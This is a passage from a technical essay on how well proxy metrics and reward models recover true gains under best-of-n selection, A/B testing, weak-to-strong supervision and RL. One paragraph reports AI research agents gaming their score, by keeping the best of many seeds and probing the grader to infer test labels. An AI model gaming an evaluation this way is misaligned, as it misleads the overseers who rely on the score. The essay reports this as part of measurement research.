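The usual solution is to select with one measurement and evaluate with another. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, assume that each candidate has K independent scores from a judge. They select a winner using K − 1 of the scores, evaluate it with the remaining one, and repeat with each score held out in turn. This gives an unbiased estimate of the value of selecting on K − 1 scores. They prove that no method can use the same K scores to get an unbiased estimate for selection on K or more. For selection on exactly K, one new score for the winner would be enough.

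So holding out a rating does not measure the gain that selecting on the true objective would achieve. In the example above, selecting with one rating and evaluating with another gives a gain of 1.25, which would raise the proxy's apparent recovered fraction to 80%. The true figure of 57% lies between this estimate and the earlier one, and more ratings per answer would bring the two estimates closer together. Removing the bias also makes the estimate less precise. For two equally good candidates with ten normally distributed scores each, Shah and Li's formulas give the unbiased estimate a mean squared error about 70% larger than that from reporting the higher average.

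Another approach is to correct the winning estimate afterwards. *MUSE* (2025) reviews several methods, including shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and confidence intervals that account for the selection.

### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Technology companies routinely face these problems in *A/B tests*, which show a changed version of a product to a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. The true objective, often called the *north star metric*, might be whether users are still subscribed a year later. A two-week test can barely detect an effect on that, so companies use proxies such as viewing time to decide which changes to launch.

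Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between a change's true effect on the north star and its observed effect on the proxy:

$$\text{Quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + v/s}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, $s$ is how much the true effect on the proxy varies from one test to another, and $v$ is the variance of the measurement error. The error variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose proxy A has $\rho = 0.8$ and eight times as much error variance as true variance, while proxy B has $\rho = 0.5$ and its error variance equals its true variance. A's quality is 0.27 and B's is 0.35, so B is better. With ten times as many users, A's quality rises to 0.60 and B's to 0.48,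 so A is better.

This quality is closely related to the recovered fraction. If true effects follow normal distributions centred on zero, and a company launches every change that appears to improve the proxy, the quality equals the company's gain as a share of what it would gain if it knew every true effect.

Nobody observes true effects, and the correlation between observed effects can be misleading. The same users supply both measurements, so if one group happens to get more enthusiastic users, both metrics rise there. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated tests in which true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The observed effects then have a correlation of 0.53. They fit a statistical model to separate variation in true effects from measurement error.

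In 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, the method gave one proxy a quality of 0.17 and another 0.26. The first usually agreed with the long-term outcome but gave a statistically significant result in only 6% of tests. The second gave one in 37% of tests but had a much lower agreement score, 0.22 compared with 0.61. A combination of three proxies, with weights adjusted to the size of each test, reached a quality of 0.30 on tests held out from the fitting, compared with 0.28 for an earlier way of combining the same proxies. The improvement is small, and even this combination would capture only about 30% of the gain available to a company that knew every true effect. The quality figures also depend on the fitted model being right.

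Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, ask how much each launch rule would have improved the north star if a company had used it for all its past tests. Adding up the observed north star effects of the launched changes overestimates this gain because of the winner's curse. It can also favour the wrong proxy. For example, heavy users click more and stay subscribed longer, so chance differences in the number of heavy users in each group make clicks look like a good proxy, even though adding clickbait would raise clicks without keeping anyone subscribed. Running larger tests reduces this bias, but running more of them doesn't remove it.

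Chou and colleagues instead split the users in each test into folds. They apply the launch rule to all the folds but one, measure the north star effect in the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been held out once. With their simulation's default settings, including a million users in each arm of a test, their formulas imply that the simple sum is twice the true return. The cross-validated estimate is about 4% too low with ten folds and 23% too low with two, because the rule makes its choices with less data.

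Chou and colleagues then compared three launch rules on 123 past tests at Netflix. The existing rule was to launch the version with the largest significant gain on the old proxy. The second rule was the same but used a new proxy, and the third was to launch the version with the largest gain on the new proxy as long as either proxy showed a significant result. The third rule was far ahead of the second by the simple sum, but about level with it under cross-validation. They estimated that the third rule would have increased the total north star gain by more than 33% over the existing rule, and Netflix adopted it.

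The p-values for that increase were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence is only suggestive. Chou and colleagues also tried several other rules, which they omit for brevity. Choosing the best of many rules brings back some of the winner's curse, even when every estimate is cross-validated. Switching rules was still reasonable because it had little downside.

### Weak supervisors as proxies

An imperfect supervisor is also a proxy, because a model trained on its labels is optimizing agreement with the supervisor instead of correctness. Burns and colleagues designed the performance gap recovered (PGR) for this case, with a small language model standing in for people who supervise a model more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as:

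$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

The PGR measures improvement from the small model's accuracy, whereas the recovered fraction measures it from the large model's accuracy before training. For example, the small model might score 60%, and training on its labels might raise the large model from 50% to 58%, with a ceiling of 90%. The recovered fraction is then 0.20 because training improved the large model, but the PGR is −0.07 because the large model is still less accurate than the small one.

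Burns and colleagues recovered about half the gap for GPT-4 on language-processing tasks using a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. They recovered nearly 80% after adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions. But no method worked consistently across tasks, and results on reward modelling were poor. Later work found that the fraction of the gap recovered also depends on how similar the training and test data are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corrupted image.

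By 2026, researchers were using the PGR as an objective to optimize. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise it on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, whereas two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods.

The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, and some of them gamed the measure. They trained with many random seeds and kept the best-scoring result, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. They also worked out correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected, but the best score among so many submissions is still likely to be somewhat too high.

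Results on new data better show what the agents achieved. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

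## When correlation is enough

If the true values and proxy scores of the starting policy's outputs are *jointly normal*, the recovered fraction under best-of-n equals the correlation between them for every n. The proxy with the higher correlation is then the better one to optimize, so a test on labels is enough to choose between two proxies without optimizing either.

### The normal case

Jointly normal means that both quantities follow bell curves, that the average true value rises in a straight line with the proxy score, and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the true value $T$, the proxy score $S$ and their correlation $\rho$. The slope of the line is then the correlation:

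$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \rho s$$

Let $m_n$ be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. The output that best-of-n selects has an average proxy score of $m_n$, so its average true value is $\rho m_n$. Selecting on the true values would give $m_n$. The recovered fraction is the ratio of the two, and $m_n$ cancels:

$$F_n = \frac{\rho\, m_n}{m_n} = \rho$$

The next table gives the gains in standard deviations of the true value.

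| Candidates (n) | Selecting on the true value | Proxy with ρ = 0.5 | Proxy with ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

More selection always helps. The second proxy is ahead of the first by the same proportion in every row, so their ranking never reverses.

The correlation has to hold among answers to the same prompt, because best-of-n chooses between those answers. A proxy that scored every answer to an easy question high and every answer to a hard one low could correlate well with quality across a whole dataset and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same question.

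Ranking accuracy contains the same information. Draw two outputs at random and take the differences between their true values and between their proxy scores. These differences are also jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and the proxy ranks the pair correctly when they have the same sign. The probability of that is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This is because the two differences can be represented as the projections of one point onto two lines that cross at an angle $\theta$, where $\cos\theta = \rho$. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the crossing. The projections have opposite signs only if it lies in one of two wedges, each of angle $\theta$, which cover $\theta/\pi$ of the circle. The accuracy is therefore $1 - \theta/\pi$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, 0.71 gives 75% and 0.9 gives 86%. Dunlap published a conversion of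 this kind in 1994, and Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe it as part of a family of statistics meant to make research findings easier for a broad audience to understand.

Inverting the formula gives a predicted recovered fraction for a given accuracy. For Skywork and InternLM2, the first pair of reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment, the predictions are 0.38 and 0.37. Noise in the votes lowers both figures, but it should lower them about equally. The two models should therefore have produced nearly the same gain, but only InternLM2 produced a detectable one. Frick and colleagues trained with DPO instead of using best-of-n, so this is not a clean test of the formula, but it does show that the normal model can poorly predict the results of a real training run.

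### The achievable gain and the apparent gain

Now suppose that the proxy score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, with both in the same units. The squared correlation is then the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true value:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

This share also determines how much of a high score is real. Gao and colleagues give the formula, which is regressional Goodhart in mathematical form:

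$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[T] + \rho^2\,(s - \mathbb{E}[S])$$

For every point by which an output's proxy score exceeds the average, its expected true value exceeds the average by $\rho^2$ points.

So $\rho$ is the share of the achievable gain that the proxy recovers, and $\rho^2$ is the share of the proxy's apparent gain that is real. For example, suppose the true value has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3. The proxy score then has a standard deviation of 2, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Best-of-100 raises the proxy score by 5.0 and the true value by 1.25, which is a quarter of the apparent gain and half of the 2.5 that perfect selection would achieve.

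The two shortfalls need different remedies. A developer who knows $\rho^2$ can correct the forecast by shrinking every score towards the average by that factor. This doesn't change the order of the outputs, so best-of-n selects the same ones and the recovered fraction stays at 0.5 unless the proxy becomes more accurate.

Wen and colleagues used the same model to predict $\rho^2$, which they call the degree of overoptimization, from ranking accuracy. They calculated the relationship numerically, but it follows from the arcsine formula: $\rho^2 = \sin^2(\pi(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}))$. Under best-of-n, some real reward models were far from the predicted curve. With one of their reward models as the true objective, the true score hardly fell as n grew, which is consistent with the normal model. Independent normal noise cannot make the true score fall, but with another reward model as the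 true objective, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy to proxies in the first group.

### A formula that does not need bell curves

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores. Each score can therefore be replaced by its quantile $V$, the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower. Let $U$ be the quantile of the true value. If there are no ties, best-of-n returns an output $nV^{n-1}$ times as often as the starting policy does, which is the weight that Schweisthal and colleagues use. These weights average 1, which makes the gain a covariance:

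$$\mathbb{E}[T\, nV^{n-1}] - \mathbb{E}[T] = n\,\text{Cov}(T, V^{n-1})$$

Perfect selection replaces $V$ with $U$. If the true value is itself measured in quantiles, the recovered fraction is

$$F_n = \frac{\text{Cov}(U, V^{n-1})}{\text{Cov}(U, U^{n-1})}$$

Choosing the better of two ($n = 2$) is the weakest possible selection, and the recovered fraction is then $\text{Cov}(U, V)/\text{Var}(U)$, which is Spearman's rank correlation.

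As n grows, best-of-n increasingly returns the few outputs with the highest proxy scores, so a rank correlation depends mostly on outputs that best-of-100 almost never returns. Predicting the result at $n = 100$ from a rank correlation requires assuming that the relationship between proxy and true value in the middle of the range continues at the top. The normal model makes this assumption, and when proxies violate it, their ranking by improvement can change as n grows.

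The recovered fraction also depends on the units. In the normal case with $\rho = 0.5$, it is 0.5 at every $n$ when measured in standard deviations. In quantiles it is 0.48 at $n = 2$ and 0.78 at $n = 1{,}000$, because the quantile scale compresses differences among the best outputs. An answer better than 99.9% of others is less than one percentage point above an answer better than 99%, however large the difference in quality. Where the true value has meaningful units, such as years of life, it is better to keep them and use quantiles only for the weights.

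The resulting ratio, $\text{Cov}(T, V^{n-1})/\text{Cov}(T, U^{n-1})$, is a type of Gini correlation. Furman and Zitikis (2016), in *Beyond the Pearson correlation*, study this family for pricing insurance, where extreme losses are common. Their results imply that the ratio is the same at every n if the average true value rises linearly with the proxy score and the two distributions have the same shape. That shape doesn't have to be normal. In one of their examples, true value and proxy follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with tail index $\delta$, and the ratio is $1/\delta$. At $\delta = 1.5$ the variance is infinite, so the Pearson correlation does not exist, but the proxy would still recover two-thirds of the possible gain at every n.

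Extreme values alone are therefore not a problem if the proxy and the true value share them, but a difference between the shapes of their distributions is, even when the relationship is linear. Furman and Zitikis give two examples with a Pearson correlation of about 0.17. In the first, the distributions have the same shape and the recovered fraction is 0.17 at every $n$. In the second, the true value has a heavier tail than the proxy, and their formulas imply a fraction of 0.36 at $n = 2$ and 0.24 at $n = 1{,}000$.

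If correlation captures everything that matters, measuring the recovered fraction directly on a small scale should add nothing. Wen and colleagues checked how well several grades based on five answers per prompt predicted the recovered fraction at $n = 1{,}280$. The recovered fraction at $n = 5$ had a Spearman correlation of 0.666 with the fraction at $n = 1{,}280$, compared with 0.663 for the Pearson correlation between proxy and true scores, 0.664 for their Spearman correlation, and 0.656 for ranking accuracy. These differences are within the variation between test samples.

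The proxies differed only in label noise, which favored simple measures, but all four grades still left much of the result at $n = 1{,}280$ unexplained. A recovered fraction measured at low pressure seems to have the same weakness as a correlation, because it is also based on few examples from the top of the range.

### Hiring and breeding

The recovered fraction dates back to at least 1946, when Hubert Brogden, a psychologist who worked on personnel selection for the US Army, used it to work out what the correlation between a test and later job performance means to an employer. He defined a test's "selective efficiency" as the gain in average performance from hiring on the test, divided by the gain from hiring on performance itself. He showed that this ratio equals the correlation if performance rises linearly with the test score and the two distributions have the same shape. The work on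 Gini correlations leads to the same two conditions. Employers hire the top share of applicants instead of the best of n, but the same argument applies if the average score of the selected group replaces $m_n$.

By this measure, a moderate correlation looks more useful than it does when judged by the variance it explains. A test that has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance explains only a quarter of the variance in performance, but an employer who hires on it gets half the improvement that would come from knowing in advance how well every applicant would do.

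In *A New Coefficient*, Brogden (1949) explained how to calculate the ratio when the two conditions fail. In his worked example, 51 people have an average performance of 4.00. The 12 who pass a test average 4.91, a gain of 0.91, and the 12 best performers average 6.02, a gain of 2.02, so the ratio is 0.91/2.02, or 0.45. He also proposed plotting the ratio against the share of applicants selected, in a "curve of selective efficiency". This is a recovery curve with the selection ratio as the measure of pressure. If the curve is flat apart from chance variation, the correlation is a sufficient summary. If it slopes, an employer can choose the test that works best at the selection ratio they plan to use. Brogden warned that anyone who picks a cut-off because the ratio looks high there should check it on new data. Online experimenters take the same precaution against the winner's curse.

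He also described tests designed for one cut-off, with questions that about the right share of applicants can answer. Such a test separates applicants well near the cut-off and poorly elsewhere, so its overall correlation is a poor guide to how useful it is at that cut-off.

Animal and plant breeders use a related formula for *indirect selection*, which means selecting on one trait to improve another. They rarely observe the genetic value they want to improve. A cow's milk yield, for instance, also depends on its feed and health, so even a direct measurement of the target trait is a noisy proxy. Let $h_Y$ be the correlation between the measured target trait and its genetic value, $h_X$ the same correlation for the other trait, and $r_g$ the correlation between the two genetic values. With equally strong selection, the ratio of the gains is

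$$\frac{\text{gain from selecting on the other trait}}{\text{gain from selecting on the target trait}} = \frac{r_g\, h_X}{h_Y}$$

Suppose $h_Y = 0.4$, $h_X = 0.8$ and $r_g = 0.7$. The ratio is 1.4, so selecting on the other trait improves the target trait 40% faster than selecting on the target trait itself. The other trait is an imperfect stand-in, but selecting on it works better because breeders can measure it much more reliably.

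The same can happen with reward models. If half of the variance in a person's rating of an answer is noise, selecting on one rating recovers 0.71 of the possible gain. A reward model trained on many people's ratings that has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality would recover more. Optimizing the human ratings directly is then worse, even ignoring the cost. The recovered fraction can therefore exceed 1 when its denominator is based on noisy measurements.

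### A better proxy or a larger search

In the normal model the gain is $\rho m_n$, so a developer can increase it by improving the proxy or by searching more candidates. With 1,000 candidates, raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases ranking accuracy from 67% to about 70% and the gain from 1.62 to 1.94 standard deviations. Keeping $\rho$ at 0.5 and searching ten times as many candidates, 10,000, gives almost the same gain, 1.93.

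Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, applied this reasoning to drug discovery. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose almost 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved enormously. Through the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. In their model, a candidate's score on a laboratory test and its eventual clinical outcome are jointly normal, and their correlation is the test's *predictive validity*. A company screens many candidates and develops those that score above a threshold.

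Scannell and Bosley measure success by the share of selected candidates that turn out to be good drugs, not by the average gain. Over much of the range they examined, changing the correlation by 0.1 affected that share more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, even screening several orders of magnitude more candidates hardly helped. They suggest that most people in drug discovery would regard a 0.1 difference in correlation as lost in experimental noise, but a tenfold increase in screening as large.

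Adding tests does not easily make up for low validity. In one calculation, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test that correlates at 0.9 with the outcome requires 14 candidates for every good one found. Three successive tests that correlate at 0.6 with the outcome and with one another require 70, and a smaller share of the candidates that pass are good. A second test can even lower the success rate if it correlates strongly with the first and weakly with the outcome. Agreement between two proxies is therefore poor evidence that either is good.

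Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that costs rose because the most valid disease models led to good treatments and were then no longer needed, which left researchers with worse ones. Their mathematical model shows that a small decline in validity could have cancelled out large gains in speed, but not that validity did decline. It also assumes that one correlation describes all candidates, including the top one in ten million. Their results with other distributions were often similar but sometimes different. The practical advice, to improve a weak proxy before searching harder with it, does not depend on the exact numbers.

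### When the size of the scores matters

Best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between scores, but many training methods respond to it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyzes one of the simplest, which collects outputs, keeps the successful ones, and trains the policy to imitate them. This method makes an action 20% more likely if it succeeds 20% more often than average.

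A developer may define success by a proxy, such as a score above some threshold. Let $Q(a)$ be the true success rate of action $a$ and $\tilde{Q}(a)$ its success rate on the proxy. Imitating the proxy's successes multiplies the probability of each action by $\tilde{Q}(a)$ divided by its average, so the true gain is $\text{Cov}(Q, \tilde{Q})/\text{mean}(\tilde{Q})$. Imitating true successes gains $\text{Var}(Q)/\text{mean}(Q)$. Russo's Proposition 7.1 is the ratio of the two:

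$$\frac{\text{true gain using the proxy}}{\text{true gain using true success}} = \frac{\text{CV}(\tilde{Q})}{\text{CV}(Q)} \times \text{Corr}(Q, \tilde{Q})$$

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The first factor, an amplification factor, measures how much more sharply the proxy separates actions than true success does. The identity is exact and doesn't assume normal distributions or linear relationships.

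The amplification can be very large. Russo gives an example with two equally likely actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Because these rates are so close, imitating true successes barely changes the policy and raises the success rate by 0.005 percentage points, one hundredth of the possible improvement. Suppose that under a proxy the same actions succeed 10% and 30% of the time. The correlation is 1 because there are only two actions and they are in the right order. The amplification factor is 50, so the gain is 0.25 percentage points, half of the possible improvement. By the definition used so far, this proxy has a recovered fraction of 50.

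A proxy with a lower correlation can therefore produce the larger gain. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 and an amplification factor of 2 has a ratio of 1.2, compared with 0.9 for a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and no amplification. But the first proxy also moves the policy further. Russo proves that the squared coefficient of variation equals the chi-squared divergence (an alternative to KL) of the policy from its starting point. If a developer shrinks the larger of the two updates until both policies have moved equally far, the amplification factor becomes 1, and the ratio equals the correlation for any distributions.

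Raising the threshold for success can increase amplification but reduce correlation. Russo illustrates this with 100 actions that earn rewards between 0 and 1. One reliably earns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often earn close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable action passes 92% of the time and the others about 30%, so imitation gains roughly two and a half times as much as it would using the true rewards. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable action passes only 1.5% of the time, less often than the others, so the correlation becomes negative and amplification increases the harm.

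The identity covers a single decision and a single round of training. In a longer task, it compares the gains from changing one decision while the starting policy makes the rest. The correlation and the amplification are averages over the actions that the starting policy already takes. After the update, the policy takes different actions, so a developer has to measure both again before using them to predict the next round.

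## Why the ranking of two proxies can reverse under stronger optimization

The ranking of two proxies can reverse when one orders most of the outputs better and the other orders the few highest-scoring outputs better. Weak optimization depends mostly on how well a proxy orders the bulk of the outputs, but as optimization gets stronger, more of the selected outputs come from the top of the proxy's ranking. Under best-of-2, 19% of them come from the top 10%, compared with 97% under best-of-32. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, about half come from the top 1%.

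### Two proxies that change places

Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's outputs is uniform between 0 and 1. Proxy A scores every output at its true quality, except that it reverses the order of the best 20%, so an output of quality 0.8 gets a score of 1 and a perfect output gets 0.8. Proxy B orders the best 10% correctly but reverses the order of the other 90%, so the worst output gets a score of 0.9.

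Proxy A misorders a pair only when both outputs are among the best 20%, which happens 4% of the time, so its ranking accuracy is 96%. Proxy B misorders a pair whenever both outputs are in the lower 90%, which happens 81% of the time, so its accuracy is 19%. Someone comparing the proxies on labeled pairs would therefore choose A.

Both proxies' scores are also uniform, so a score of $u$ is the same as a quantile of $u$. The average true quality at each quantile is:

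$$Q_A(u) = \begin{cases} u & u \le 0.8 \\ 1.8 - u & u > 0.8 \end{cases} \qquad Q_B(u) = \begin{cases} 0.9 - u & u \le 0.9 \\ u & u > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

Best-of-n gives quantile $u$ the weight $nu^{n-1}$, so the true quality of the selected output is $\int_0^1 Q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du$. For the two proxies this works out to:

$$J_A(n) = 1.8\,(1 - 0.8^n) - \frac{n}{n+1}\left(1 - 2 \times 0.8^{n+1}\right)$$

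$$J_B(n) = 0.9^{n+1} + \frac{n}{n+1}\left(1 - 2 \times 0.9^{n+1}\right)$$

Selecting on true quality would give $n/(n+1)$, and the starting policy averages 0.5.

| Candidates (n) | True quality, A | True quality, B | Recovered fraction, A | Recovered fraction, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.664 | 0.424 | 0.98 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0.787 | 0.446 | 0.96 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 0.848 | 0.588 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
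| 32 | 0.830 | 0.941 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

B overtakes A at 20 candidates. The true quality of A's picks peaks at 12 candidates and then falls towards 0.8, because a larger search finds more of the outputs that A wrongly puts first. B is worse than random selection until the sixth candidate, but the quality of its picks approaches 1 as the search grows.

B is a deliberately extreme example, since no sensible developer would keep a proxy that is usually wrong. But a milder version would also overtake A, at 15 candidates. This version would order the best 10% correctly and rank the rest at random below them. Its accuracy would be 59.5%, close to that of the reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment.

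Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call a rise followed by a fall in the true score "reward hacking", and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". They tested a version of proxy A on 60,000 summaries that a language model wrote for one prompt. They set the true score equal to a reward model's score, except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. The true score of the selected summary rose and then fell as n grew. Because they built the error into the true score themselves, the experiment does not show how often reward models fail this way.

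### Errors at the top under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also puts more weight on higher proxy scores. If training finds the best policy for a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, each output's new probability is its starting probability times a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate the true reward of this policy under two main assumptions. The true reward of the starting policy's outputs is uniform between 0 and 1, and the proxy score is a deterministic function $f$ of the true reward, rearranged so that the scores are also uniform. Their Theorem 1 then gives the average true reward as:

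$$J = \int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of an output with proxy score $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight that the policy gives to that score. The formula is the same as the one for best-of-n, except that exponential weights replace $nu^{n-1}$. The theorem also shows that the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, because every such $f$ produces the same uniform scores. For a given $\beta$, every proxy therefore moves the policy equally far.

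Proxies A and B satisfy these assumptions. At $\beta = 0.05$, the policy is 2.0 nats from the starting policy, and the formula gives true rewards of 0.845 for A and 0.842 for B. With slightly stronger optimization, B has the higher true reward. Under best-of-n, the ranking also reverses at about 2.0 nats.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the win rate against KL for several functions of these two kinds. When the proxy reversed the order of the best outputs, the win rate looked acceptable at low KL and collapsed as KL grew. When the proxy ordered only the best 10% correctly, the win rate approached the optimum at moderate KL. When it ordered the best 40% correctly, the win rate was close to the optimum even if the rest were in the worst possible order.

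Their conclusion that accurately ranking high-quality outputs is sufficient holds only if bad outputs stay out of the top of the proxy's ranking, as they do in the functions plotted. Suppose a proxy ranks 99% of outputs perfectly but puts the worst 1% above all of them. Its ranking accuracy is 98%, and it makes no mistakes among the best outputs. Yet best-of-100 would return an average true quality of 0.37, which is worse than random selection. The errors that matter are those among outputs with high *proxy* scores, whatever their true quality.

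The assumption of a deterministic function is also restrictive, because it gives two answers of equal quality the same score and so rules out a preference for longer answers, for example. Replacing $f^{-1}(u)$ with the average true reward at score $u$ removes this restriction. The assumption that every proxy has uniform scores matters more, because reinforcement learning responds to the gaps between scores. A real proxy that spreads out its top scores can move the policy further than another proxy with the same ranking.

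### Training with rubrics that separate the best answers

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether proxies that judge top answers more accurately produce better models when used in training. Their proxies were *rubrics*, weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone, then refined it by comparing two answers, identifying what distinguished them, and adding or changing criteria. The answer pairs labeled "good" came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, those labeled "great" came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those labeled "diverse" came from a larger set of strong models.

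They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each type of rubric and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. They also measured how often each type of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of answers from the starting model and from the stronger model. They counted ties as errors, so this accuracy could fall below 50%.

| Rubric | Accuracy, starting model's answers | Accuracy, stronger model's answers | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
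|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The most informative comparison is between rubrics refined on one good pair and rubrics refined on one great pair. A label test on the starting model's answers would favor the good-pair rubrics by 1.2 points, but the great-pair rubrics were 3.6 points more accurate on the stronger model's answers and produced the better model in all three domains. This is not a clear reversal, because the 1.2-point difference is within sampling error for 1,000 prompts. It does suggest that accuracy on better answers can matter even when accuracy on ordinary ones is about the same.

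The other rows are harder to interpret. Using four great pairs instead of one improved accuracy on both kinds of answers, so either improvement could explain the better training result. Adding diversity raised the win rates even though accuracy on the stronger model's answers fell slightly.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may have exaggerated the gains. But the great pair also scored higher than the good one on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, by 0.316 to 0.291, and the diverse pairs reached 0.351. In longer runs on health and finance, models trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics refined on a single pair peaked early and declined quickly. Models trained with the diverse rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

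### Heavy-tailed error

The example puts proxy A's errors at the top by design, but random error can have a similar effect if very large errors are common enough. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as the normal distribution is.

Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right, with a true value of 1, or wrong, with a true value of 0. Two proxies each add an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 to the true value, so both have a correlation of 0.45 with it. The error is normal for one proxy and follows a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, for the other. The next table shows the share of selected answers that are right.

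| Candidates (n) | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 65% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% |
| 100 | 94% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 62% |

Given one right and one wrong answer, the heavy-tailed proxy scores the right answer higher about 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the normal proxy. Most of the heavy-tailed proxy's errors are smaller, because a few very large ones account for much of its variance. It is therefore better for choosing between two answers but much worse for choosing among 1,000.

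An answer with a score of 10 is either a right answer with an error of 9 or a wrong answer with an error of 10. Under the normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly right. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, it is only 1.7 times as likely, so the answer has a 63% chance of being right, compared with 85% for an answer with a score of 2.

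Gui and colleagues prove that three outcomes are possible when the true value is bounded and the error is independent of it. With normal error, the selected output's true value approaches the best possible value. With an exponential tail, the true value levels off. In the example above, Laplace error with the same standard deviation would make it level off at 80% right. With a heavy tail, the true value eventually returns to the starting average.

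In their simulations, when the error followed a t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value started to fall by the time there were 512 candidates, at all six correlations they tried. It fell later and by less when the correlation was higher. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at 512 candidates, even though it must eventually fall.

A very high correlation does not prevent the fall. In one calculation in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the proxy's correlation with the goal is above 0.998, but power-law error still brings the true value back to its starting average. The paper also gives a rough rule for such error: selecting less than a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. The rule is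 too pessimistic for weak proxies. It would rule out any selection with the heavy-tailed proxy in the table, but selecting among ten answers with that proxy raises the share that are right from 50% to 82%.

Heavy-tailed error is also much less harmful if the true value has an even heavier tail. The paper proves that when both follow power laws and the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among the very highest scores approaches 1. An extreme score is then more likely to come from an exceptional output than from an exceptional error.

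### Why a KL penalty may not help

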